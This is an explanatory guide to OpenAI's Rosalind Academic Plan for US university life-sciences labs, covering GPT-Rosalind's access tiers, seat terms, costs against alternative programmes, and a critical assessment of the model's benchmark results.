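# OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan: sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for university labs

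## What OpenAI launched and what GPT-Rosalind is

On October 15, 2026, OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives life-sciences labs at US universities sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biological research that OpenAI restricts to approved users. Approved labs get the model, a set of research tools, and a workspace, which is a shared ChatGPT account whose administrator controls members and settings. The plan offers up to 30 free seats for 12 months, according to Sina Finance (2026).

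In *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, OpenAI presents the plan as a way "to help more academic scientists access" the model. Some university scientists already had a route to access. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI's help page for the model, explains that organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement (OpenAI's contracts for institutions) can apply under that agreement. A lab whose university has an Enterprise agreement applies through the university. The Academic Plan is for labs at US universities without an Enterprise agreement. For these labs, the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads the lab, or a designated lab lead applies.

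### A general model with extra training in biology

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason through a problem in steps, write code and operate other software. A general model learns a good deal of biology during this training. A developer can specialise the finished model by continuing its training on material from a single field.

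OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it released in June 2026, by training GPT-5.5, its flagship reasoning model at the time, on additional life sciences data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The two models perform about equally outside biology, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored higher on OpenAI's own biology research tests. It often did so using fewer tokens, the pieces of text in which OpenAI counts and prices a model's work.

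OpenAI also changed which questions the model will answer, and for some labs this could matter more than the scores. General models decline some advanced biology questions because the answers might help someone build a weapon. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology queries but still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon. The main protection is therefore OpenAI's control over who can use the model. Under an arrangement it calls trusted access, OpenAI reviews an applicant's identity, purpose and controls before giving them access. Only labs that have run into refusals from ordinary models benefit from this change, and those that run into them every week might benefit a lot.

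The system card describes the training in two sentences and names no datasets, so applicants cannot look up whether it focused on their subfield. The one exception is virology, which OpenAI did not specifically train the model on. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored below plain GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, so its specialisation in biology may not extend to a virology lab's work.

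GPT-Rosalind does most of its work with data through other software. Single-cell RNA sequencing, for example, measures which genes are active in each of thousands of separate cells, and produces files far too large to paste into a conversation. OpenAI advises researchers to leave the files where they are, point GPT-Rosalind to the directory or database, and ask a specific research question. The model then helps choose an analysis, runs the steps on the files and interprets the results. Researchers can do this in Codex, OpenAI's agent that writes and runs code and works on a user's files.

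OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, published with the June release, includes a worked example. A scientist has records of tumour DNA from patients' blood and wants to find mutations that might inform treatment. One add-on turns the records into an interactive notebook that shows which alterations recur, and the scientist chooses KRAS G12C, a change of a single amino acid in a protein that drives many cancers. A second add-on collects published evidence on that target, the drugs that inhibit it and how tumours become resistant. The scientist then inspects the altered position and the drug's binding pocket in a structure viewer, and the session ends with options for follow-up work. This vendor demonstration gives a good idea of how the tools work together, but it uses a heavily studied mutation and so gives little indication of how the model would perform on a target with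 few published studies.

GPT-Rosalind is a different kind of tool from AlphaFold, a structure predictor that computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. GPT-Rosalind takes a question in ordinary language and works on it by reasoning, searching and running code. WinBuzzer's *GPT-Rosalind* (2026) draws this contrast and places the model's strengths in handling evidence, analysis and experiment planning.

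The two kinds of model can work together. For one test in the system card, OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 five candidate proteins designed to bind the same target, along with the predicted structures. AlphaFold 2 had already scored all five as likely binders. Only one actually bound, and the model had to identify it using a computer and a browser. This division of labour may not last, however. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. The GPT-6 models did not have the Rosalind training.

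### From a US enterprise preview to university labs

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI limited access to qualified enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The model was a research preview, or trial release, and using it did not draw on customers' existing credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The early customers and partners The Decoder lists are mostly drug, biotechnology and software companies, but they include one part of a university, the School of Pharmacy at the University of California, San Francisco.

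OpenAI then widened access on May 29 with a separate programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness. Academic groups can also apply, and OpenAI invites projects that would benefit from using GPT-Rosalind through the API, the interface through which a lab's own programs call a model. The Academic Plan includes no API access, so the biodefence programme may suit a lab with a defensive project that needs it.

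GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed on June 3. At the same time, OpenAI extended eligibility to organisations outside the United States and began offering an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account. Rosalind Workbench, a research environment with its own viewers and guided analyses, launched on August 28, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 024* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. OpenAI ended the model's research preview on September 11, and published prices took effect on October 5.

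Institutional customers have had a published price since October 5, and OpenAI announced the Academic Plan ten days later, on October 15. The announcement focuses on scientific opportunity, but the timing matters to a lab's budget because the plan spares an approved lab the cost of its sponsored seats while the offer lasts. On October 30, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a newer generation of the model. The model that was the latest GPT-Rosalind when OpenAI announced the plan was therefore replaced at the top of the range within the month.

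### The model, the Workbench and the plugins

OpenAI uses the name Rosalind for more than the model. On its product page, *Rosalind*, the company describes Rosalind as a life-sciences brand that brings the GPT-Rosalind model to researchers through Rosalind Workbench. According to OpenAI's help page, nobody needs GPT-Rosalind to use the Workbench, and having the Workbench does not confirm that an account has the model. Torres describes the Workbench as "built on GPT-Rosalind", which could mislead readers into thinking that it comes with access to the model.

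GPT-Rosalind is the part that reads a question, reasons about it and decides which steps to run. It is also the only part that needs OpenAI's approval. A subscription does not include it, and in a workspace that has it, the person in charge must also give each user permission.

Scientists work in Rosalind Workbench, which runs in Codex and ChatGPT and has viewers for biological structures, sequences and genomic data. At launch it had guided workflows for three sequencing tasks: quality control of FASTQ files (the raw output of a sequencing machine), bulk RNA sequencing (which measures gene activity averaged over a whole sample) and single-cell RNA sequencing. The Workbench is still a research preview, although GPT-Rosalind no longer is.

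Plugins are add-ons that connect a model to scientific tools, databases or set procedures. OpenAI has two for this field. The Life Sciences Research plugin, released at the April launch, links a model to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, and includes ready-made procedures for tasks such as looking up a protein structure or searching for a sequence. The Life Sciences NGS Analysis plugin handles next-generation sequencing (NGS) data. It checks the inputs, runs the analysis and records how it produced each result. All Codex users can run both plugins with OpenAI's ordinary models, but installing them does not give access to GPT-Rosalind.

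Because of this separation, a lab can try the Workbench and both plugins on its own data before applying for access, using a general model for the reasoning. If the results are already good enough, the remaining reasons to apply are the general model's refusals and whatever the specialised training adds. If the results are poor because the procedure does not suit the lab's data, a different model may not fix them.

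### Research and Discovery

OpenAI approves organisations for GPT-Rosalind at one of two levels, Research or Discovery. Each level has its own models and biological safeguards, and OpenAI decides which one an organisation qualifies for based on its application.

| | Rosalind Research | Rosalind Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Frontier biological research | Everyday scientific work: reviewing literature, analysing data, writing code, interpreting protocols, planning experiments |
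| Models | GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | Rosalind 5.5 with safeguards specific to this tier |
| Monitoring | Less strict than Discovery | Stricter than Research |

The two 5.5 entries appear to be the June model with different safeguards, and GPT-6 Rosalind Research appears to be the model that OpenAI's October 30 addendum calls GPT-Rosalind-6. Discovery users cannot select either Research model, and moving up to Research requires a further review. Within the Research tier, OpenAI has opened the GPT-6 model only to a limited set of approved organisations, which can use it in Codex and ChatGPT's Work tab but not in the Chat tab.

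This arrangement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement on September 11, when it ended the preview, that all eligible organisations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models as they came out. An organisation with Discovery approval is eligible by any ordinary reading, but it does not get the GPT-6 model. A lab should plan around the tier rules rather than the September statement.

OpenAI does not say which tier the Academic Plan provides in the help page that defines the two tiers, nor does it name a specific model for the plan. It describes the plan as a route to "GPT-Rosalind" and tells approved users that their approval and activation instructions determine which models they can select. Under that wording, different labs could receive different tiers.

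An approved lab can reasonably expect at least a 5.5 model, since both tiers include one, but access to GPT-6 Rosalind Research is not assured. Discovery seems the likelier tier for most labs because OpenAI describes it as suited to literature reviews, data analysis and coding, which are routine work in university groups. This is an inference from the tier descriptions, and OpenAI may have decided otherwise.

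Discovery's stated purpose covers a group that wants help with sequencing data and papers. The tier matters much more to a group that wants GPT-Rosalind because general models keep refusing its questions. In June, OpenAI described a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology, but it has since added safeguards to Discovery, and the help page does not explain what they block. The PI of such a group should ask OpenAI which tier is on offer before applying.

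## Working out whether a lab qualifies and what the offer is worth

To qualify for the Rosalind Academic Plan, a lab must be at a US university without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement and want GPT-Rosalind for life-sciences work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a place, because OpenAI reviews and verifies each applicant.

### Who can apply

OpenAI limits the plan to university labs, which appears to exclude independent non-profit institutes, government laboratories and hospitals that are not part of a university. A scientist who runs a group at such an institute and also holds a university post would need to ask OpenAI which affiliation counts.

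The PI or lead applies for the whole lab, so a graduate student cannot sign up alone. Approval covers only that lab, even if other labs share its university email domain. This could be awkward for a core facility, which runs sequencing and analysis for many groups on a campus. OpenAI's approvals cover internal work by authorised personnel, so a client lab whose members want to use the model themselves probably has to apply separately.

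The best guide to whether a lab meets the life-sciences condition is OpenAI's list of uses for the model: drug-target research, genomics and sequencing, protein analysis, medicinal chemistry, literature synthesis, bench troubleshooting and experiment planning. OpenAI thinks it suits bioinformaticians, computational biologists and early discovery biologists best. A lab's work probably matters more than the name of its department. A computer science group that studies genomes could easily argue that it qualifies, as could an ecology group that sequences soil samples. An ecology group that mostly counts birds would have little use for the model even if OpenAI approved it.

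The Enterprise condition is the easiest to get wrong, because a PI may not know which contracts the university has signed. OpenAI describes the Academic Plan as separate from ChatGPT Edu, its university subscription, but does not explain on its GPT-Rosalind help page whether an Edu contract counts as an Enterprise agreement. Individual schools and departments also buy their own software. *Claude Team for Scientists*, the University of Maryland's guide for its researchers to a competing Anthropic offer, describes an engineering school with its own Anthropic plan at a university without a campus-wide Enterprise agreement with the company. A PI in a similar position with OpenAI should ask the university's administrator before applying, as OpenAI advises anyone unsure which agreement applies.

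### What the plan includes and leaves out

The plan offers up to 30 free ChatGPT Business Standard seats for 12 months, according to Sina Finance, which relayed the terms from OpenAI. OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind mentions complimentary seats but not their number or duration, and refers applicants to a separate page for the terms. A PI should check both figures there before planning a year of work around them.

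ChatGPT Business is OpenAI's self-serve plan for teams, and Standard is the cheaper of its two kinds of seat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*, a Standard seat includes ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. It costs $20 per user per month with annual billing, or $25 with monthly billing. Thirty seats would cost $7,200 to $9,000 a year, though a lab of eight would use only eight of them. Buying these seats would not give a lab access to GPT-Rosalind.

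Standard seats have usage limits, including a five-hour limit that the more expensive Premium seats do not have. OpenAI gives no figure in the overview or the GPT-Rosalind help page for how much GPT-Rosalind work a sponsored seat covers. This is a serious gap for a lab with sequencing data, because one long analysis can use far more tokens than a day of questions about papers. The owner of an ordinary Business workspace can buy credits to go past the limits. All users in the workspace share these credits, which expire 12 months after purchase. The PI should ask whether a sponsored lab can spend them on GPT-Rosalind.

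The plan includes neither API access nor API credits, which limits what a lab can automate. A lab member can ask GPT-Rosalind in Codex to write a script that processes ten thousand gene descriptions, but the script cannot send each description to GPT-Rosalind for a judgement. Sina Finance describes the exclusion as part of the plan's first phase, so OpenAI may add API access later, but a lab should not count on it.

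Since a lab can use the Workbench and the plugins anyway, the value of the offer lies in the seats and the model.

OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind does not explain what happens to the seats after 12 months. If they become ordinary paid seats, the lab will be charged even for those it isn't using, because OpenAI bills a Business workspace for every seat at the start of each billing cycle, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. A lab with eight members would then owe $750 a month for 30 seats instead of $200 for eight. The PI should therefore take only the seats the lab needs and put the end date in a calendar. Payment could also be a problem, because OpenAI accepts purchase orders and invoice billing only under a negotiated contract, and a university that pays for everything by purchase order may need months to arrange one.

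### What GPT-Rosalind costs without sponsorship

OpenAI publishes prices for Enterprise customers who pay by the token. It charges separately for input (the text the model reads), cached input (text the model has read recently and can reuse at a discount) and output (the text it writes). Each charge is the number of tokens in millions multiplied by the matching price, and the cost of a job is the sum of the three charges.

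Suppose one analysis in Codex uses 400,000 tokens of new input, 2 million tokens of cached input and 40,000 tokens of output. Cached input is the largest amount because an agent rereads much of the earlier work at each step. Token use in real analyses will vary widely.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the example analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
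| GPT-5.5 Rosalind, Research or Discovery | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | $15 | $1.50 | $75 | $12.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general model) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (general model) | $10 | $1 | $50 | $8.00 |

The 5.5 model costs the same in the Research and Discovery tiers, so a lab that expects to use it can ignore price when choosing between them. GPT-6 Rosalind Research costs three times as much as the 5.5 model. GPT-6.1 Sol is much cheaper than both, but it is a general model, and the savings could disappear if it needs several attempts at a biology problem. Web searches add $10 per thousand, plus the tokens for whatever the model reads.

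Prices are much the same for programs that call the model directly through the API. OpenAI set the API price of the 5.5 Research model at the same $5, $0.50 and $25. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's API price list, lists GPT-6 Rosalind at $15 for input and $75 for output, plus a charge for storing text in the cache.

### The alternatives

Institutional access is the closest substitute for the Academic Plan because it is the only other general route to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI offers it worldwide to eligible organisations that pass its trusted-access review. These organisations can also use the API with separate approval, so this route is better for groups that want to build the model into their own software.

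The Rosalind Biodefense Program gives approved projects free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API. OpenAI wants projects in areas such as epidemic modelling, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and asks applicants for a budget and a plan for sharing their results. An immunology lab with a vaccine project might fit, but a lab that studies how fruit flies develop would have trouble showing that its work is relevant.

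ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is much broader, but its standard offer is OpenAI's individual subscription, ChatGPT Plus, which does not include GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (November 16) announced 50,000 new grants, available first-come, first-served from November 23, each covering a recipient and up to two collaborators. The recipient must be a faculty researcher or postdoc who has published in an eligible field within the past three years, according to the programme's help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Collaborators can come from another academic institution. All three seats end on the same date, so someone who joins in month ten gets two months.

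R&D World notes that ChatGPT Edu covers a whole institution, so a PI cannot buy it for one lab. R&D World also mentions OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which gives API credits to qualifying projects. A lab that needs to run a general model over thousands of records could try that instead.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has an offer for research groups. It opened 10,000 seats to scientists around the world for one year, according to its *Expanding our support for scientists*. PIs at non-profit research institutes can apply as well as those at universities, and a group can have up to 25 seats, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. Anthropic explains what happens when the offer ends more clearly than OpenAI's help page does. After 12 months, seats renew at the plan's current price, and Anthropic notifies the group's administrator first. It may also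 return a group to standard pricing after 90 days without activity.

Anthropic limits researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models. Its more capable Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also be used to do harm. Anthropic is setting up a separate programme with the US government for access to its Mythos-class models and has begun enrolling life scientists, but the free seats do not include these models. Anthropic's offer may therefore not help a lab that wants to avoid refusals.

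| Route | Who qualifies | Model | Price | Duration | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Life-sciences labs at universities without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement | GPT-Rosalind; tier depends on approval | Free, up to 30 seats | 12 months | US |
| Institutional GPT-Rosalind | Organisations that pass trusted-access review | GPT-Rosalind, by tier | Usage rates and contract terms | Set by agreement | Worldwide, if eligible |
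| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams with defensive or public-health projects | GPT-Rosalind through the API | Free for approved use | No standard term published | No country limit in the application terms |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Faculty and postdocs with recent publications | General ChatGPT models | Free, three Plus seats per grant | Up to 12 months | Supported countries |
| ChatGPT Edu | Universities as institutions | General ChatGPT models; GPT-Rosalind needs separate approval | Set by contract | Set by contract | Not limited to the US |
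| Anthropic's team plan for scientists | PIs at universities and non-profit institutes | Claude, up to Opus-class for biology and chemistry | Standard $0; Premium $15 per month | 12 months | Worldwide |

### The yearly cost for a lab of eight

A lab of eight people who each run ten of the example analyses a month would run 960 a year. These would cost $3,840 with GPT-5.5 Rosalind or $11,520 with GPT-6 Rosalind Research. The same number of tokens would cost $1,344 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

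Under the Academic Plan, the lab pays nothing in the first year if its work fits within the seat limits. After that, eight Standard seats would cost $1,920 a year with annual billing. If the lab also had to buy all its GPT-Rosalind use, at rates close to the Enterprise rates for the 5.5 model, the total would reach $5,760. Business workspaces buy extra use with credits, so the actual cost could differ. The lab would also need to confirm that its approval for the model continues once it starts paying.

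Each grant for academic researchers covers only three people. A lab of eight would need three grants to cover everyone, and three of its members would each have to qualify for and win one. With a single grant, the other five people would pay a total of $1,200 a year for their own Plus subscriptions, at the $20 monthly price in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*.

| Route | Cost in the first year | Yearly cost after any sponsorship ends |
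|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Academic Plan | $0 within seat limits | $1,920 for seats; about $5,760 if all GPT-Rosalind use costs extra |
| Institutional GPT-Rosalind | $3,840 (5.5 model) or $11,520 (GPT-6), plus any contract fees | The same |
| Rosalind Biodefense | $0 for approved API use | $3,840 or $11,520, before GPT-6 cache-storage charges |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | $0 with three grants; $1,200 with one | $1,920 |
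| ChatGPT Edu | No public seat price; set by the university's contract | The same |
| Anthropic, Standard seats | $0 | $1,920 at the current regular price |
| Anthropic, Premium seats | $1,440 | $9,600 at the current regular price |

The Academic Plan gives a lab free access to GPT-Rosalind, which it cannot easily get elsewhere. Free seats alone are a weak reason to choose the plan, since a lab can get them for general models from Anthropic or through OpenAI's researcher grants. At this level of use, free GPT-Rosalind is worth up to $3,840 a year at list price, and less to a lab that would have been content with a general model. A lab that used it more would save more, until it reached the unpublished limit on its seats.

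### Three labs

An eight-person immunology lab at a US university without an Enterprise agreement should apply to the Academic Plan. The application takes the PI some time, and the lab can keep using general models while it waits. Before accepting, the PI should get the tier, the GPT-Rosalind allowance and the price after month 12 in writing. The PI should also ask when the 12 months begin. If the period starts at activation, as it does for the researcher grants, a lab that activates in winter but gets its sequencing data in spring would waste part of its free year.

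If the same lab were at a university with an Enterprise agreement, the PI would go to the university's administrator or OpenAI account team instead. This lab could be worse off financially than the one without an agreement, because its use is billed at the contract rates. The university might cover the bill or pass it on to the lab, so the PI should ask which before anyone runs a large job. But the lab may get API access and stronger data protections, which could matter more than a few thousand dollars if it handles patient records. If the university refuses to apply, the PI can look at the researcher grants or Anthropic's plan, or at Biodefense if the project is suitable.

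A lab outside the United States cannot use the Academic Plan, and OpenAI forbids sharing credentials, so a US collaborator cannot lend it a login. The lab's main route to GPT-Rosalind is an institutional application under an Enterprise or Business agreement. For eight Business seats, it can budget the same $1,920 to $5,760 as a US lab whose sponsorship has ended, although OpenAI's seat prices vary by country. If the lab mainly wants fewer refusals, it could first try another OpenAI trusted-access programme, which lets vetted organisations use the company's general models for legitimate biology. If it only wants help with code and papers, Anthropic's free seats are probably the cheapest place to start.

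## Judging how much the specialised model adds

In OpenAI's own tests, published in June, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5, the general model it was built from, by a little in genomics and chemistry and by more in lab troubleshooting and broad research questions. OpenAI has since released general models that score far above GPT-5.5 in genomics and chemistry, so a lab joining the Academic Plan now may do better in those fields with a current general model than with the Rosalind model it is likely to get.

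### What the four tests measure

OpenAI relies on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. LifeSciBench is the broadest. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues report that 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote its 750 tasks. These range from interpreting evidence to designing experiments, and just over half come with files such as gel images, spreadsheets or DNA sequences. In one task, the model receives gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer. It must group the spots on the slide, identify the main cell type in each group and recommend one or two targeted therapies. The model can browse the internet but can reply only once.

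Experts wrote roughly 25 marking criteria for each task. In the cancer example, recognising that the slide has no cluster of immune cells earns 10 points, and naming the protein HER2 as a possible target earns 3. A reply passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points. GPT-5.5 marks the replies, according to Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

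*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) has 103 problems in genomics and quantitative biology. The problems use simulated data, so Li and Ho could plant faults and still know the right answer. The model gets a set of files, a short question and ordinary Python tools, with no hint about the method.

One GeneBench problem concerns a study that invited 520 people. The model must find the genetic variant most strongly linked to their untreated LDL cholesterol and estimate its effect. Some of the people take statins, which lower their readings. Those who came for a blood test tended to have higher cholesterol than those who stayed away. Two of the 60 variants also have technical faults. A model that corrects for the statins and removes the faulty variants, but does not correct for the people who stayed away, gets the wrong answer and scores nothing.

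GeneBench problems contain between 3 and 13 decisions of this kind, and Li and Ho estimate that a typical problem would take an unaided expert 10 to 40 hours. Marking is pass or fail, so a run that gets six of seven decisions right scores the same as one that goes wrong at the start. A model with a low score may therefore still be useful for genomics, but its final number should always be checked.

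MedChemBench covers medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into drugs. The model has to read chemical structures, predict a compound's potency and toxicity, choose which compounds to improve and work out how to make them. LabWorkBench covers laboratory experiments. The model has to link changes that real scientists made to a protocol with their effects on the result. For both tests, OpenAI reports the share of tasks a model gets right on a single attempt, but its system card doesn't give the number of tasks or the marking rules.

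### The June scores

OpenAI reported these results in the June system card. The last column divides the score by the number of tokens the model wrote.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in score | Change in tokens written | Gain in score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 points | 7.2% fewer | 18.0% |
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 points | 31% fewer | 53.7% |
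| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 points | 5.3% fewer | 19.6% |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 points | 3.3% more | 4.4% |

The gain on GeneBench is about one extra problem solved out of 103, which a researcher would be unlikely to notice. The gain on LabWorkBench is about one extra correct answer in every 14 questions, which a group that troubleshoots protocols every week might notice. In two similar tests from OpenAI's risk evaluations, however, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led by 9 points on unpublished protocols but trailed by 1 point on published ones.

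OpenAI has published two sets of results for LifeSciBench, and they don't match. The system card gives GPT-Rosalind 63.4% and GPT-5.5 58.8%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gave pass rates of 36.1% and 25.7%. Partial credit does not explain the difference, because the average shares of points earned, which Liu and colleagues report as 57.6% and 51.9%, are also below the system card's figures. The test may have changed, since OpenAI described six areas of work in its June 3 announcement and seven in the later paper. GPT-Rosalind leads in every comparison, by 4.6 to 10.4 percentage points. The later figures are the better guide because Liu and colleagues explain how they calculated them.

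In the later results, GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 29.9%. On tasks that came with files or links, GPT-Rosalind passed 28.1% and GPT-5.5 passed 21.9%. GPT-Rosalind's lead was therefore 15 points on text-only tasks but 6 on the tasks that look most like a lab's work with its own data.

GPT-Rosalind's success rate rose most, by about 8 percentage points, on marking criteria about explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising results. It rose by only 0.1 points on criteria about constructing something exact, such as a DNA sequence. The model passed only 24.0% of tasks that required a sequence or structure as the answer, and 14.8% of those that required a number. The extra training therefore seems to help most with discussing biological questions, and hardly at all with designing a construct that a scientist could order from a supplier.

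Jiao described the difference similarly when Buntz asked what GPT-Rosalind adds to OpenAI's two life-sciences plugins. Jiao said the model has deeper knowledge for interpreting results, "but the workflows will run well with GPT-5.5."

### Performance per token

OpenAI does not show these accuracy scores among the benchmark results on its Rosalind product page. It advertises increases in "performance per token" instead, and the largest is 53.7%, for GeneBench. The figure follows from the system card:

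- GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 21.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 20.4%, so the ratio of the scores is 21.6 ÷ 20.4 = 1.059.
- GPT-Rosalind-5.5 wrote 16,721 tokens per problem on average and GPT-5.5 wrote 24,270, so the ratio of tokens is 16,721 ÷ 24,270 = 0.689.
- Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.537, an increase of 53.7%.

The 53.7% increase is calculated correctly, but nearly all of it comes from shorter answers. GPT-Rosalind solves about 22 of every 100 problems in the genomics test, and GPT-5.5 solves about 20. Readers could easily mistake the figure to mean that GPT-Rosalind solves 53.7% more problems.

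Score per token can also rise while a model gets worse. A model that stopped after 5,000 tokens and passed 10% of GeneBench would beat GPT-5.5 by 138% on this measure, despite being right only half as often. The measure also changes the order of the results in the table, where GeneBench has the smallest gain in accuracy but the largest gain per token.

Shorter answers have some value because sponsored seats have usage limits, and a lab may get more work done before reaching them if the model writes less. But shorter answers save little money. At the list price of $25 per million output tokens, the 7,549 tokens saved on each GeneBench problem are worth about 19 cents. Even ten minutes of a postdoc's time spent finding a mistake in the analysis costs the lab far more, so accuracy matters more for most labs.

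### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and it sells the model that scored highest. It also uses LifeSciBench to guide its work on GPT-Rosalind. When a developer uses a test this way, its model will usually improve faster on that test than on other tasks, even if the developer never trains it on the questions.

OpenAI has a strong defence against the charge that LifeSciBench favours its product. It had 453 reviewers assess the tasks, none of whom had written them, and more than 96% agreed that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. The use of GPT-5.5 to mark the answers is harder to defend, since a model may favour answers that resemble its own. This bias would probably affect GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 about equally, because one was developed from the other. It is a bigger problem for the comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 23.6% of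 tasks and scored highest outright on 214 of the 750.

Academic labs have another reason for caution. The tasks in LifeSciBench are based on industry work, and everyone who wrote them had at least two years' experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. One of GPT-Rosalind's largest gains was in translation, the step from laboratory findings to patients, where its pass rate rose from 36.8% to 57.7%. That is useful to a group with a drug candidate, but a group that studies how plants respond to drought can't assume it would see the same gain.

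Models are trained on public text, which may include the answers to a published test. OpenAI avoids this on LabWorkBench by using proprietary data, but outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test or check it for faulty questions. Jiao said that OpenAI would put portions of the other three tests on independent leaderboards, but did not include LabWorkBench, which produced the largest gain in the June table.

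The most serious weakness is that some of the differences are small. OpenAI's system card has no error bars and does not give the number of runs. A model that tries 103 problems once each and passes 21% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Repeated runs and comparing the two models problem by problem would narrow this, but a gain of 1.2 points could still be chance. The 10.4-point gain in the LifeSciBench pass rate is much harder to dismiss because it comes from 750 tasks. The system card does not give the number of LabWorkBench questions, and the gain there would be convincing with 750 but doubtful with 100.

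GPT-5.5's score on GeneBench also depends heavily on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. In their April paper, Li and Ho found that GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of problems at medium effort, 22.2% at high and 25.0% at the highest setting. The last two scores exceed the 21.6% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI does not give the effort settings for its June comparison, and GPT-Rosalind might also improve with more effort. Still, a lab that runs GPT-5.5 at medium effort could probably gain more by raising the effort than by switching to GPT-Rosalind.

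Some of the GeneBench problems were also faulty. Four weeks after the June release, Li and Ho (2026) introduced a harder successor with 129 problems in *GeneBench-Pro*. They withdrew three of the original 103 problems because of fatal issues and substantially redesigned another 54. If OpenAI used the original set for the June comparison, it included three fatally flawed problems, and the two models' scores differed by only about one problem. The GeneBench result is therefore no real evidence that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is more accurate in genomics.

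### Newer general models

OpenAI's first claims for GPT-Rosalind, made in April, are out of date because they concern an earlier model. On BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, the April model scored 75.1% and the general GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, according to The Decoder. Liu and colleagues describe BixBench as mostly saturated, meaning that current models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them.

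The other headline result in April came from a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model had to predict the function of unpublished RNA sequences and design new ones. OpenAI reported that the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at prediction and around the 84th at design, in a comparison with 57 earlier expert scores. But a lab that asks the model for ten predictions doesn't know which is best until it has done the experiment.

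It is more useful to compare GPT-Rosalind with the general models a lab can use now. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its next flagship model, includes biology scores for that model and for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model. The table lists these scores beside the June results. The GPT-5.5 score on GeneBench-Pro comes from Li and Ho.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
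|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| GeneBench-Pro | – | 12.0% | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | – | – |

Differences of a few points across the table mean very little, because these are not controlled comparisons. OpenAI took each September score from whichever effort setting gave the best result, and it may have changed the tests since June. For example, it calls the September version of LifeSciBench "Gold v1", a label it did not use in June.

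In medicinal chemistry, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 22 points above GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and even GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points ahead. A change in the test could account for some of this gap, but only a large one would erase the lead. A chemistry group should assume the newer general model is better until its own trials show otherwise.

Genomics is probably similar, but the evidence is less direct. OpenAI's system card gives GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score only on the original GeneBench, where it was 1.06 times GPT-5.5's. If the ratio were the same on GeneBench-Pro, GPT-Rosalind would score about 13%. That estimate could be wrong by several points, but the score would have to be nearly three times as high to match GPT-6 Astra's. A competitor may have been ahead as early as June, when Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.0%.

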